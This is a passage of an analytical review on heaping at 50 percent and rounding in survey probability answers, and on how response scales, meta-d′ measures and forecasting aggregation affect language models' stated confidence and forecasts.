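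The Health and Retirement Study used a narrower follow-up question in 2008. Its interviewers asked 15,727 people for the chance that mutual fund shares would be worth more in a year. When someone answered 50, the interviewer asked whether they thought a rise and a fall were about equally likely or were unsure about the chances. Gouret (2015) reports the results in *What can we learn from the fifties?*

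| Answer in 2008 | People | Share of all respondents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50, and unsure about the chances | 2,124 | 13.5 |
| 50, without saying they were unsure | 1,275 | 8.1 |
| "Don't know" instead of a number | 2,998 | 19.1 |
| Refused to answer | 101 | 0.6 |
| Any other number | 9,229 | 58.7 |

Of the 3,399 people who answered 50, 62 percent then said they were unsure. Nearly 3,000 others had said "don't know" straight away. So of the roughly 5,100 people who said they were unsure or didn't know, about four in ten had first answered 50. Kleinjans and van Soest suggest that some people may answer 50 because they find it more socially acceptable than saying "don't know" or refusing to answer.

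The two options in this follow-up overlap somewhat. Someone who knows nothing about shares could reason that prices can only go up or down, see no reason to favour either, and judge the two equally likely. That person might choose either option. The same reasoning would work poorly for the chance of dying within a year, because everyone knows that most teenagers survive. A 50 that comes from ignorance is therefore much more misleading for some events than for others.

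### How many 50s are only rounded

Without a follow-up question, researchers need assumptions to estimate how many 50s are fifty-fifty answers. Kleinjans and van Soest made such an estimate using the answers of 14,584 people in the Health and Retirement Study between 1994 and 2006. They reasoned that people who round to the nearest 50 turn a belief of 40 into 50, but also turn 15 into 0 and 85 into 100. Coarse rounding could therefore explain all the 50s if a question also produces many 0s and 100s, but if it produces few of them, some of the 50s need another explanation.

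They applied the model to four questions. Rounding could explain almost all the 50s on three of them, which were about receiving an inheritance, leaving one, and working full-time past age 62. The fourth, about the chance that poor health would limit the person's work within ten years, had many more 50s than the others and few 0s and 100s. Using the model, they found no rounding to the nearest 50 on that question and attributed a substantial share of the answers to the fifty-fifty response.

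These results seriously challenge the view that every tall bar at 50 is a sign of ignorance, but they depend on the model. Kleinjans and van Soest assume that beliefs follow a bell curve cut off at 0 and 100. In the invented example above, a smooth curve of beliefs combined with coarse rounding would fit the second group as well as the first, even though half of the second group had no idea. They also assume that a person who rounds to the nearest 50 does so in the same way across the whole scale, so they can misjudge how people round.

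The subject of the question probably explains some of the disagreement with the follow-up studies. People approaching retirement know whether their parents are alive, what they own and when they hope to stop working. They have less information to help them predict the stock market or their health in ten years. *Survey response in probabilistic questions and its impact on inference*, which models the pensions that Dutch workers expect, also estimates that rounding is common and uninformative focal answers are few. A share of fifty-fifty answers measured on one question therefore shouldn't be applied to another.

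### Uninformative answers that are not 50

The follow-up in the Health and Retirement Study went only to people who had said 50, which assumes that everyone who gave another answer, such as 30 or 80, knew what they meant. Gouret tested that assumption with three waves of the Survey of Economic Expectations, from July 1999 to March 2001. The survey asked people to imagine investing $1,000 in a mutual fund. Interviewers first asked for the lowest and highest amounts the investment might be worth a year later, and then for the percent chance that it would be worth more than each of four amounts.

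Gouret checked whether the first of those probabilities agreed with the range. For example, a person who gave a range of $600 to $1,100 was then asked the chance of having more than $500. Having just called $600 the lowest possible value, that person should answer close to 100 percent. Gouret allowed for people who use "lowest" loosely by accepting up to a 10 percent chance of falling below it, so any answer from 90 to 100 was consistent. He called an answer uninformative if it was at least 40 points outside the consistent range, which here means 50 or lower.

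| | July–Nov 1999 | Feb–May 2000 | Sept 2000–March 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who gave a first probability | 415 | 342 | 474 |
| Answers of 50 | 80 | 66 | 90 |
| 50s identified as uninformative | 56 | 44 | 50 |
| Other answers identified as uninformative | 30 | 27 | 33 |
| 50s as a share of uninformative answers (%) | 65 | 62 | 60 |

Most of the other uninformative answers were ordinary multiples of 10 or 5. Removing every 50 from these data would still leave more than a third of the answers Gouret identified as uninformative. In a smaller sample of 979 people, limited to those whose answers let him estimate a full distribution of returns, 50s made up 74 percent of the uninformative answers. He summarizes their share as no more than about 70 percent.

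The table also seems to show that between 56 and 70 percent of the 50s were uninformative, close to the 62 percent in the Health and Retirement Study. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gouret's rules could never count a 50 as informative. The method works only when the amount in the first question lies outside the person's range, where a 50 is always at least 40 points off. When the amount lies inside the range, almost any answer could be consistent, so Gouret left those answers unclassified.

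His counts allow a rougher check. When the amount was outside people's range, where 50 makes no sense, 17 percent still answered 50. When it was inside, where 50 can be a real belief, 24 percent did. The gap suggests that some people meant their 50. But if ignorance produces the same 17 percent in both groups, it accounts for about 210 of the 236 answers of 50, or nearly nine in ten. This estimate is uncertain because people who name wide ranges may differ from those who name narrow ones. It still suggests that most 50s on this question came from people who had no usable probability in mind or had misunderstood one of the questions.

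A newer survey experiment casts doubt on whether 50s deserve special suspicion. For *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?* (2019), Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari added questions about dementia to the 2016 Health and Retirement Study. After people gave the percent chance that they would develop dementia, the interviewer asked whether the number was exact or rounded. Those who had rounded could then give an exact number or a range. Nearly half of the respondents had only a range in mind. The median range was 20 points wide, and one in ten was at least 80 points wide. People whose first answer was 0, 50 or 100 were no more imprecise than the rest.

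This result conflicts with the simplest version of the fifty-fifty explanation, but this follow-up asked whether a number was exact, while the earlier ones asked whether the person knew the chances. Someone who says "fifty-fifty" to mean "no idea" hasn't rounded anything and might well call the answer exact. More educated people were also more likely to give a range, whereas in Bruine de Bruin and Carman's 2012 survey, less educated people were more likely to say they did not know. Willingness to state a range and not knowing are probably separate things, and researchers who want to measure both need to ask about both.

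A sizeable share of the people who gave a range chose one that did not contain their first answer. An interval around that answer, such as 40 to 60 for a 50, would therefore misrepresent many of them.

Researchers who delete every 50 lose information and still leave noise behind. In the 2008 Health and Retirement Study, they would throw out the 1,275 people who answered 50 but did not say they were unsure, many of whom presumably believed that shares were as likely to rise as to fall. The remaining answers would contain too few moderate beliefs. Keeping all the 50s would leave too many, so Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, proposed redistributing the excess over other values.

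Gouret measured how much the choice matters for one economic result. He used each person's four probabilities to estimate the return they expected on the investment and the risk they perceived, measured as the standard deviation of the returns. In theory, people who see more risk should expect a higher return. Among the 247 people he could classify in the 1999 wave, perceived risk accounted for only 11 percent of the variation in expected returns. After he removed the 42 people with uninformative 50s, it accounted for 43 percent. Also removing the 16 people with other uninformative answers raised the figure above 60 percent.

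Part of that improvement follows from the method. For most of these people, the first probability was the chance of making any gain. Under the normal curve Gouret fitted, a 90 percent chance of a gain means the expected return is 1.28 times the perceived risk, and a higher chance means a larger multiple. Keeping only the people who gave high answers therefore strengthens the link between return and risk, whether or not the low answers were uninformative.

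## How the response scale changes a model's stated confidence

Survey researchers can change how often people answer 50 by showing them a line instead of asking for a number. The experiment is simpler with a language model, because the scale is a few words in the prompt. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) compared thirteen scales by changing only the numbers at the two ends.

The six main models were GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, and two models each from Meta's LLaMA 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families. The questions came from three standard tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). After answering, the model rated its confidence as a whole number on a scale from "no confidence at all" to "absolute certainty". The ratings are therefore about the model's own answers,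 not about future events.

To compare scales, Dai and Wang converted each rating *c* on a scale from *l* to *u* into the fraction (*c* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*). A 19 on the 0–20 scale and a 95 on the 0–100 scale both become 0.95.

### A handful of values out of 101

On the usual scale from 0 to 100, the models used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and three of those made up most of the ratings. The last column of the table shows how often the model was right when it gave its most common rating.

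| Model | Most common rating | Share of ratings (%) | Share of the top three (%) | Different values used | Accuracy at that rating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1 | 85.3 | 21 | 85 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6 | 78.2 | 28 | 79 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9 | 81.5 | 24 | 76 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2 | 88.6 | 19 | 83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8 | 90.3 | 15 | 71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4 | 92.1 | 17 | 79 |

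Between 89 and 97 percent of the models' ratings were multiples of 5, similar to the roughly 94 percent of older Americans who gave a multiple of 5 for their chance of living to 75. The most common answer among those people was 50, while the models' ratings were near the top of the scale. High ratings are partly justified, since the models got between 68 and 81 percent of the questions right, but every model's accuracy at its most common rating was lower than the rating itself.

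How coarsely models round seems to depend on how the scale is written. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B rated their confidence in their own translations from 0 to 1, and every rating was a multiple of 0.1. Rounding to the nearest 5 percentage points would have required a second decimal place, as in 0.95. Dai and Wang tested different models on a different task, so the comparison is only suggestive.

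### Round numbers on irregular scales

A model could write 95 and 100 so often because they are round numbers, or because its confidence is near the top of a scale that happens to end in a round number. To separate the two explanations, Dai and Wang used scales whose endpoints were not both round, such as 0 to 73 and 3 to 38. The table compares the share of ratings that were multiples of 5 with the share expected if every whole number on the scale were equally likely.

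| Scale | Multiples of 5 on the scale | Expected share (%) | Observed share, lowest to highest model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 21 of 101 | 20.8 | 88.7–96.5 |
| 0–97 | 20 of 98 | 20.4 | 85.3–93.8 |
| 0–73 | 15 of 74 | 20.3 | 71.2–82.6 |
| 7–79 | 14 of 73 | 19.2 | 69.8–81.2 |
| 14–86 | 15 of 73 | 20.5 | 68.5–80.1 |
| 3–38 | 7 of 36 | 19.4 | 58.3–68.4 |
| 0–20 (two models, MMLU only) | 5 of 21 | 23.8 | 57.4–61.3 |

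Assuming that a model is equally likely to choose any value on the scale gives a crude benchmark, because confident models have good reason to use the top of the scale more than the rest. On the five irregular scales, the top value is never a multiple of 5, so a model that correctly used it to report certainty would have a lower share of round ratings. The observed shares are still three to four and a half times the expected ones.

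On the 0–100 scale, Gemini gave the top rating 68 percent of the time. On the scale from 0 to 97, about 94 percent of its ratings were multiples of 5, so at most about 6 percent can have been 97, which the prompt defined as absolute certainty. Most of the answers it had rated 100 must have received 95, some other round number, or 100 again. (Dai and Wang counted a rating as out of range only if it fell outside the scale by more than 5 percent of the scale's width, so they would have accepted a 100.) Many of Gemini's 100s therefore seem to reflect a habit of writing "100" more than a judgment that the answer is certain.

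On the scale from 3 to 38, 8.6 percent of GPT-5.2's ratings fell outside the range, as did 18.3 percent of Gemini's and 21.2 percent of Qwen3-30B's. The smaller model in each family made this error more often than the larger one. On the ordinary scales that start at 0, such errors made up about 1 percent of ratings or less.

The 0–20 scale has ordinary endpoints, but its multiples of 5 stand for 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. On MMLU, 41 percent of GPT-5.2's ratings on the 0–100 scale were 95, and 90 was also common. The equivalent ratings on the 0–20 scale are 19 and 18, which aren't multiples of 5. Yet 61 percent of the model's ratings on that scale were multiples of 5, so changing the scale must have changed some of the probabilities it gave.

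### What meta-d′ measures

A model can use only a few numbers and still use them well, if it rates its correct answers higher than its wrong ones. Dai and Wang judge this mainly with meta-d′, a measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception.

The theory starts with a simple task. Suppose a person sees a series of faint patterns, each tilted left or right, and has to say which way each one tilts. Let *H* be the share of right-tilted patterns that the person calls "right", and *F* the share of left-tilted patterns that the person wrongly calls "right". The person's sensitivity is

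$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. It turns 84 percent into 1, 50 percent into 0 and 16 percent into −1. Someone with *H* = 84 percent and *F* = 16 percent therefore has a *d*′ of 2, and someone who guesses has a *d*′ of 0.

Suppose the person also rates their confidence as high or low after each choice. Meta-d′ is the sensitivity that an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence ratings. In the theory, each pattern gives the observer a noisy signal, which averages +1 for right-tilted patterns and −1 for left-tilted ones when *d*′ is 2. The observer says "right" if the signal is above zero and reports high confidence if it is far from zero. The efficiency ratio is meta-d′/*d*′. A ratio of 1 means that the person's ratings use all the information behind their choices, and a ratio of 0.5 means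 that the ratings are only as good as those of an ideal observer with half the person's sensitivity.

Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced this measure in 2012, and Dai and Wang cite them for it. The formula in their own paper is different, however. It sorts the model's answers into correct and wrong ones, and counts a rating as high if it is above a cut-off of 0.9 or 0.95:

$$\Phi^{-1}\big(P(\text{high}\mid\text{correct})\big)-\Phi^{-1}\big(P(\text{high}\mid\text{wrong})\big)$$

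The formula's result can differ from meta-*d*′, even for an ideal observer. An ideal observer with a *d*′ of 2 that reports high confidence whenever the signal is more than 1 away from zero does so for 59 percent of its correct choices and 14 percent of its wrong ones. Its meta-*d*′ is 2 by definition, so its ratio of meta-*d*′ to *d*′ is 1. The formula instead gives 1.30, and a ratio of 0.65.

The result also depends on how readily the observer reports high confidence. The formula gives 1.12 if the observer does so whenever the signal is more than 0.5 from zero, and 1.42 if the threshold is 1.5. The observer is equally good at judging its own choices in all three cases, and the standard method returns 2 each time. The main reason to use meta-d′ is to separate the quality of the ratings from a general tendency to give high ones.

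The other half of the ratio, *d*′, is also unclear. Dai and Wang calculate it with the same formula and the same confidence ratings as the first half, so the ratio would be exactly 1 if the cut-off were also the same. They say *d*′ uses "the model's own Type-1 decision criterion", the point at which an observer switches from one choice to the other. A model that solves a mathematics problem and writes out a number has no such point. Their ratios are easier to defend as a rough score for comparing one model across scales than as a measure of the share of available information that its ratings use.

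Some of the figures Dai and Wang report also contradict each other. Gemini was right 79 percent of the time when it gave a rating of 100, and 78 percent of the time overall. So of every 100 answers, 22 were wrong, and about 14 of those had the highest possible rating, which means no correct answer could be rated above them. Even if Gemini's lower ratings separated right from wrong answers perfectly, its AUROC could be at most about 0.57, or 0.62 if calculated for each test and then averaged, but Dai and Wang report 0.79. The figures for Qwen3-30B conflict in the same way. At least one set of numbers must be wrong, so small differences between scales need confirmation from another study.

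### Scales with fewer steps

The next table gives the efficiency ratios that Dai and Wang report for seven of their scales.

| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 | 60–100 | 3–38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
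| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Every model did best on the scale from 0 to 20. Six models gained between 0.03 and 0.07 over the 0–100 scale, and a seventh, Llama-3-8B, which was tested only in this comparison, gained 0.08. The expected calibration error also fell by 0.02 to 0.04, although that measure becomes unstable when so many ratings share a few values. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, the gain stayed at 0.03 when Dai and Wang raised the temperature to 1, told the model that it was a well-calibrated forecaster, or swapped the meanings of the scale's two ends.

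Each step on this scale is worth 5 points, the unit to which the models usually round. If a model that already rounds to the nearest 5 simply divided its old ratings by five, every score would stay the same. The improvement, if it is real, must therefore come from answers that changed. Perhaps "95" is a stock answer that a model gives with little regard to the question, while "19" is not. Consistent with this, multiples of 5 fell from about 90 percent of the two tested models' ratings to about 60 percent on the new scale.

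The cut-off may also contribute to the difference between scales. On the 0–10 scale, only a 10 counts as above 0.9, while on the 0–20 scale both 19 and 20 do. The formula depends on how many ratings are above the cut-off, so it can favour one scale over another even when the ratings are equally informative.

Of the five scales that start at 0, the scale from 0 to 5 gave the worst result for every model. The psychological research that Dai and Wang cite favours five to seven categories for people, but such studies usually judge a scale by how reliable the answers are and how much people like using it. The scale from 0 to 100 has ten times as many steps as the scale from 0 to 10 but evidently added little information, since their results differed by no more than 0.03 in either direction.

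### When the scale starts at 60

In another set of prompts, Dai and Wang kept the top of the scale at 100 and raised the bottom. On a scale from 60 to 100, a rating of 60 means no confidence, 80 means 50 percent and 95 means 87.5 percent. Raising the bottom to 20 made almost no difference. At 40 the ratios began to fall, and at 60 they were 0.16 to 0.23 lower than on the usual scale.

The models did not spread their ratings over the 60–100 range. The middle 90 percent of GPT-5.2's ratings covered about 12 points on the 0–100 scale but only about 3 points, close to the top, on the 60–100 scale. Its calibration error doubled, from 0.08 to 0.16. If GPT-5.2 had kept writing 95, the error would probably have fallen, because a 95 on the 60–100 scale converts to 87.5 percent, which is closer to its actual accuracy at that rating. The increase in error suggests that its ratings moved up toward 100.

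Some of the drop in the ratio may again come from the 0.9 cut-off, since a rating of 95 counts as high on the 0–100 scale but only ratings of 97 or more do on 60–100. But the calibration error doesn't depend on that cut-off, and it increased for all six models, so the 60–100 scale did make the ratings worse. Researchers should not remove the bottom of the scale, even if a model never seems to use low numbers.

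### Smaller scales and Bayesian problems

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) reports that smaller scales made the answers less accurate in one experiment. The questions were Bayesian problems, in which the model has to update a probability given new evidence. For example, suppose 10 percent of people have a disease, and a test detects 80 percent of cases but also gives a positive result for 5 percent of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, 80 with the disease and 45 without it will test positive, so a person who tests positive has a 64 percent chance of having the disease. Because each problem has a correct answer, Jhang could measure each response's error in percentage points.

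Four models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 Super and Spark X2.6) each answered 16 such problems twice on scales from 0 to 100, 0 to 13 and 0 to 15. One version of each problem gave its figures as percentages and another as frequencies. Jhang had registered the analysis in advance.

| Figures in the problem | Scale | Average error compared with 0–100 (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
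| Percentages | 0–13 | +6.8 | 4.3 to 9.2 |
| Percentages | 0–15 | +6.8 | 4.9 to 8.8 |
| Frequencies | 0–13 | +8.2 | 5.7 to 10.5 |
| Frequencies | 0–15 | +11.5 | 7.6 to 16.1 |

The smaller number of steps can't account for these increases. One step on the scale from 0 to 13 is worth 7.7 points, so rounding an answer to the nearest step changes it by at most 3.8 points. On the scale from 0 to 15, the limit is 3.3 points. All four intervals lie above those limits. The models more likely made mistakes in converting their answers. A probability of 64 percent is 8.32 on the first scale and 9.6 on the second, and both are hard to work out without writing down the calculation. Jhang names errors in mental arithmetic as a possible cause but did not test for them.

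Smaller scales made copying from the prompt less visible, but Jhang found no sign that they reduced it. When the figures were percentages, a number from the problem reappeared in 31 percent of the responses on the 0–100 scale, and in only 1 or 2 percent on the smaller scales. This drop doesn't show that the models stopped copying, because a model can't write "80" on a scale that ends at 13. When Jhang converted the answers back to percentages, the scale made no detectable difference to how often they landed close to one of the problem's figures. The answers on the smaller scales were also worse.

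In an earlier exploratory test by Jhang, smaller scales reduced Qwen3-8B's error on such problems but increased Gemma's. A reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, was almost exactly right on every scale.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Dai and Wang recommend a smaller scale, while Jhang's results seem to count against one. The measures used explain part of the difference. Meta-d′, like AUROC, depends on how well the stated confidences rank the answers, not on their exact values. Suppose a model should report 90 percent for one answer and 60 percent for another. On a scale from 0 to 13 it should write 11.7 and 7.8, but it writes 10 and 7, which stand for 77 and 54 percent. The ranking is still correct, but the percentages are 13 and 6 points too low.

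That can't be the whole explanation, because Dai and Wang also found a lower calibration error on the 0–20 scale, and calibration depends on the exact numbers. The tasks also differ. A model solving a Bayesian problem usually calculates a percentage first and then has to convert it to the scale, while one rating its own answer has no calculated percentage to convert and can give "19 out of 20" directly.

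The choice of scales probably matters most. To convert a percentage to the 0–20 scale, a model divides by 5, while the 0–13 scale requires dividing by 100 and multiplying by 13. Dai and Wang also found that awkward scales did harm. Every model's efficiency ratio was 0.06 to 0.09 lower on the 0–73 scale than on 0–100. So both experiments suggest that unfamiliar scales make a model's numbers worse. Neither shows whether 0–20 would help or hurt on questions that call for a calculation, because Jhang did not include that scale in the registered test. Until someone tests it, 0–100 is the safer choice for those questions.

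### Telling a model to avoid round numbers

A researcher could also keep the usual scale and ask the model not to round. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 additions to a simple forecasting prompt, including "Make sure that your predictions do not unnecessarily favour round numbers." Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, forecast 100 events from ForecastBench due to be settled in December 2024.

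The instruction did not improve the forecasts. With it, the Brier score was 0.011 worse in the main analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and models, and 0.007 worse in a simpler comparison. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the large number of prompts. The average forecast was 47.9 percent with the instruction and 45.3 percent without it, so the instruction may have shifted some forecasts by more than a few points.

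Schoenegger and colleagues' test was too small to detect the benefit of removing rounding, even if the instruction had worked perfectly. When beliefs are calibrated and evenly spread, rounding to the nearest 10% adds about 0.0008 to the Brier score. With 389 pairs of forecasts, the standard error of the difference they measured was about 0.005, six times as large. Detecting an effect this small reliably would take roughly 100,000 pairs. The result does show that the instruction brought no large gain.

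A better test would check whether the forecasts became more informative as well as less round. A model can follow the instruction by writing 72% instead of 70%. Unless events given a 72% chance happen more often than those given 68%, the finer numbers only make the forecasts look more precise.

### Why models round

People sometimes round to save effort, but this reason may not apply to models, since writing 37 normally takes a model no more computation than writing 40. People also round when their knowledge is vague, and models might do the same. The finding that 11 steps served the models about as well as 101 could mean that a model has only a coarse signal of whether its answer is right, or that it has a finer signal but never uses the extra steps.

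Dai and Wang attribute the rounding to how often numbers appear in training text. A model may write "95" more often than "93" because "95" was more common in that text. Models do assign higher probabilities to number tokens that are multiples of 5, but this would be true under any explanation in which they learned to round from text.

Overall frequency can't explain everything, however. Small numbers are more common than large ones in ordinary text, and 10, 20 and 50 are at least as common as 95. For a model to give 95 most often, it must have learned which numbers are common in statements about confidence, such as "95 percent sure". The people who made those statements were rounding, so the frequency account is hard to tell apart from the alternative, that models learned to round from the way people use numbers.

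The two accounts differ on whether the meaning of the number matters. A model that had learned to round probabilities as people do should choose numbers that stand for round probabilities. On the scale from 3 to 38, 30 stands for 77.1 percent and 35 for 91.4 percent. Someone rounding a probability would have no reason to pick those values, yet about 60 percent of the ratings on that scale were multiples of 5. These ratings and those on the scale from 0 to 97 suggest that the models favour numbers that look round, whatever they stand for. People might do the same on such a scale, but surveys have little reason to use one, so there is no good human comparison.

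Neither account explains why the models favour different ratings. Qwen3-235B most often gave 95 and Qwen3-30B most often gave 100, although they belong to the same family and probably learned from similar text. Differences in size or later stages of training may also matter. Researchers could test the frequency account more directly with a model whose training text is public. They could count how often each number appears in statements about confidence and in the text as a whole, then check which counts the model's most common ratings follow.

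## Do models answer 50 percent when they do not know?

When models rate their confidence in their own answers, they mostly give numbers near the top of the scale, so these ratings include few 50s. Questions about the world are more useful for studying fifty-fifty answers, because a model may have no idea whether something will happen. Findings on such questions seem to conflict. Models avoid the middle of the scale when they judge everyday situations, yet developers of forecasting systems complain that models hedge toward 50.

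### Ratings of everyday inferences

In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same 210 short inferences, called ProbCOPA. Each item has a situation, such as a drought in the region, and a possible effect, such as "The crops perished" or "The water became contaminated." The items come from an older test of common sense, which asked which of two effects was more likely. Kamath and colleagues split each pair so that every effect got its own rating from 0 to 100.

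They recruited 328 English speakers online, and 25 to 30 of them rated each item. They also presented every item 30 times to each of eight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek-R1.

People's ratings had three peaks, near the bottom, middle and top of the scale, with many ratings in between. The models rarely gave a middle rating. GPT-5 gave the most, but it seldom chose the exact centre. Gemini 3's median ratings were close to people's for items that people found very likely or very unlikely, but differed for the items in between. When 30 new people rated 30 of the items, their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the original ones, so carelessness among the human raters can't explain the difference.

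The human peak in the middle doesn't show that people were giving fifty-fifty answers. People and models both saw a guide that divided the scale into labelled ranges, such as 35 to 49 for "somewhat unlikely". Only 0, 50 and 100 had their own labels, and the label for 50 was "Totally even chance". That label may have drawn answers to exactly 50, but also made respondents less likely to use 50 to mean "no idea".

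The two groups also did slightly different tasks. People moved a slider, which tends to reduce answers of 50 percent in survey experiments, while the models wrote a number. People had also practised, with feedback, on five examples covering the low, middle and high parts of the scale. The models got the guide but no examples, so the practice may explain some of the difference.

If several people answered 50 out of ignorance, an item that most people rated near 10 should have a second, smaller peak at 50. Kamath and colleagues tested every item for a second peak and found no statistically significant one. But with about 28 ratings per item, their test could easily miss three or four such answers. They also found no item that people closely agreed was moderately likely. People disagreed most about the items with medians near the middle.

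Gemini 3's 30 ratings varied less than people's on every item, and the other models' ratings almost never varied more than people's. This is partly expected, since 30 replies from one model are more like one person answering 30 times than like 30 people. Pooling ratings across models narrowed the gap but did not close it. Assigning the models different personas had little effect. Raising the temperature often made the models produce endless random text before their ratings varied as much as people's.

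Kamath and colleagues see the lack of middle ratings as a sign of overconfidence. The items have no recorded outcomes, though, so nobody can check whether people or models are closer to the truth. On some items, a rating far from 50 looks more sensible. One item is about the probability that a girl's father read her a story, given that she looked pale. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lists other things he might have done, such as giving her medicine or taking her to a doctor. With many possible reactions, each can have only a modest probability. Kamath and colleagues found such alternatives in 90 of the 100 reasoning texts they inspected. A person who answers 50 to the item about the father may mean only that he might or might not have read a story.

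### The claim that models hedge

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten runs of a model independently search the news and forecast an event, another model call tries to settle their disagreements, and a formula then pushes the result away from 50 percent. Alur and colleagues added the formula because they believe models "hedge toward 0.5". For example, they say a model may give 60 percent to an event whose true probability is 85 percent. They think the likely cause is training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's replies and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind people prefer.

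This claim is about answers being pulled toward 50 percent, not about extra answers at exactly 50. Alur and colleagues support it with two excerpts from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. In one, asked whether a corporate bond index would rise within a month, o3 lowered its probability from 62 to 60 percent. In the other, asked whether the swimmer César Cielo would keep a world record, it lowered its probability from 98 to 97 percent to allow for "low-but-non-zero unknowns".

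These are weak examples. The changes are only one or two points. According to o3's response, the bond index rises in about 61 percent of months, so a forecast of 60 percent was reasonable. The swimming question ran from 21 July to 20 August 2024, which included the Paris Olympics, so a 3 percent chance of a new record was not obviously too high.

The better evidence is that the formula improved the forecasts. It raises the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), to the power √3:

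$$\hat p=\frac{p^{a}}{p^{a}+(1-p)^{a}},\qquad a=\sqrt3\approx1.73$$

This adjustment turns 60 percent into 67 and 80 percent into 92. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, it lowered the Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108. But it leaves 50 percent unchanged, so none of the gain came from correcting fifty-fifty answers. The largest gains came from forecasts between 20 and 40 percent and between 60 and 80 percent. The shrinkage was also much milder than in the illustration. Even with 2.27, the exponent that best fitted the system's forecasts, the formula turns 60 percent into 72, not 85.

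The formula also improves superforecasters' predictions. When Alur and colleagues applied it to them, the best exponent was 1.72, almost the same as the one they had chosen for the models, even though the superforecasters had not been trained on human feedback.

Both sets of forecasts combine several opinions. The superforecasters' figure for each question was the median of about eight people's forecasts, and the system starts from ten runs. Combining forecasts can produce shrinkage even when no forecaster hedges. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two forecasters each find a different clue that raises its probability to 80 percent. Each clue alone makes the odds 4 to 1. If the clues are independent, together they make the odds 16 to 1, or 94 percent, but the average of the two forecasts is still 80 percent. Ten runs of one model probably find much of the same evidence, which would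 make this effect smaller, but a test on combined forecasts can't separate the effect from hedging.

Averaging can even create 50s. If five runs give 20 percent and five give 80, the average is 50, although no run gave that answer. A histogram of averaged forecasts therefore does not show how often a model answered 50. Alur and colleagues describe their forecasts as clustered away from 0 and 100, but do not report how many were exactly 50. To find an excess of 50s, a researcher would need to count them in single replies and compare that count with the counts for 40 and 60. Comparing it with the counts for 49 and 51 would be misleading, because rounding makes those answers rare anyway.

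Other forecasting records don't show the same shrinkage, so hedging is not a general property of model forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), the same formula made another set of averaged model forecasts slightly worse, raising the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.154. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,614 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, and found that the models' stated probabilities were too extreme.

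### What happens without news

If models answer 50 when they don't know, taking away their information should produce more 50s. Alur and colleagues ran a relevant experiment, although they designed it to measure the value of searching the news. In August 2025, they ran their system on open prediction markets, where people bet on future events, once with search and once without. The system normally uses o3, whose training data ended more than a year earlier.

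In the experiment, 64 markets closed within days. The system's Brier score on these was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. If the system had answered 50 percent to every question because it lacked news, it would have scored 0.25. Without search, then, it must have given many forecasts that were far from 50 percent and on the wrong side. For example, a forecaster who always says either 10 or 90 percent would score 0.361 by being wrong 44 percent of the time.

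The formula that pushes forecasts away from 50 percent may have made the wrong ones worse, but it can't have moved any forecast of exactly 50. The sample is small, and a few surprising events could have affected several markets at once. Even so, a model that answers 50 when it lacks information would be unlikely to produce this result. One possible explanation is that o3 treated old facts as current, in which case nothing would have prompted it to express ignorance.

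### Simulated survey respondents

Some economists have asked whether models could stand in for respondents in expectation surveys. If they could, a simulated panel should reproduce both the average answer and the heaping of answers at 50 percent.

Rillo (2025), in *Representative Agents in Disguise*, compared simulated answers to the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations with the real ones. Rillo gave Meta's Llama 3 8B the age, sex, education and income of 200 real respondents. For each of 13 months, the model answered as each of these people, giving point forecasts of inflation and house prices over the next year. Its prompt usually included a news article from the person's area.

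The average simulated forecast followed the real average fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76 for inflation and 0.47 for house prices. But the simulated respondents disagreed far less than real people do. Rillo also measured how much of the variation in answers came from stable differences between respondents and how much from month-to-month changes.

| Share of variation explained (%) | Inflation, people | Inflation, simulated | House prices, people | House prices, simulated |
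|---|---|---|---|---|
| By who was answering | 47.2 | 6.0 | 52.3 | 3.1 |
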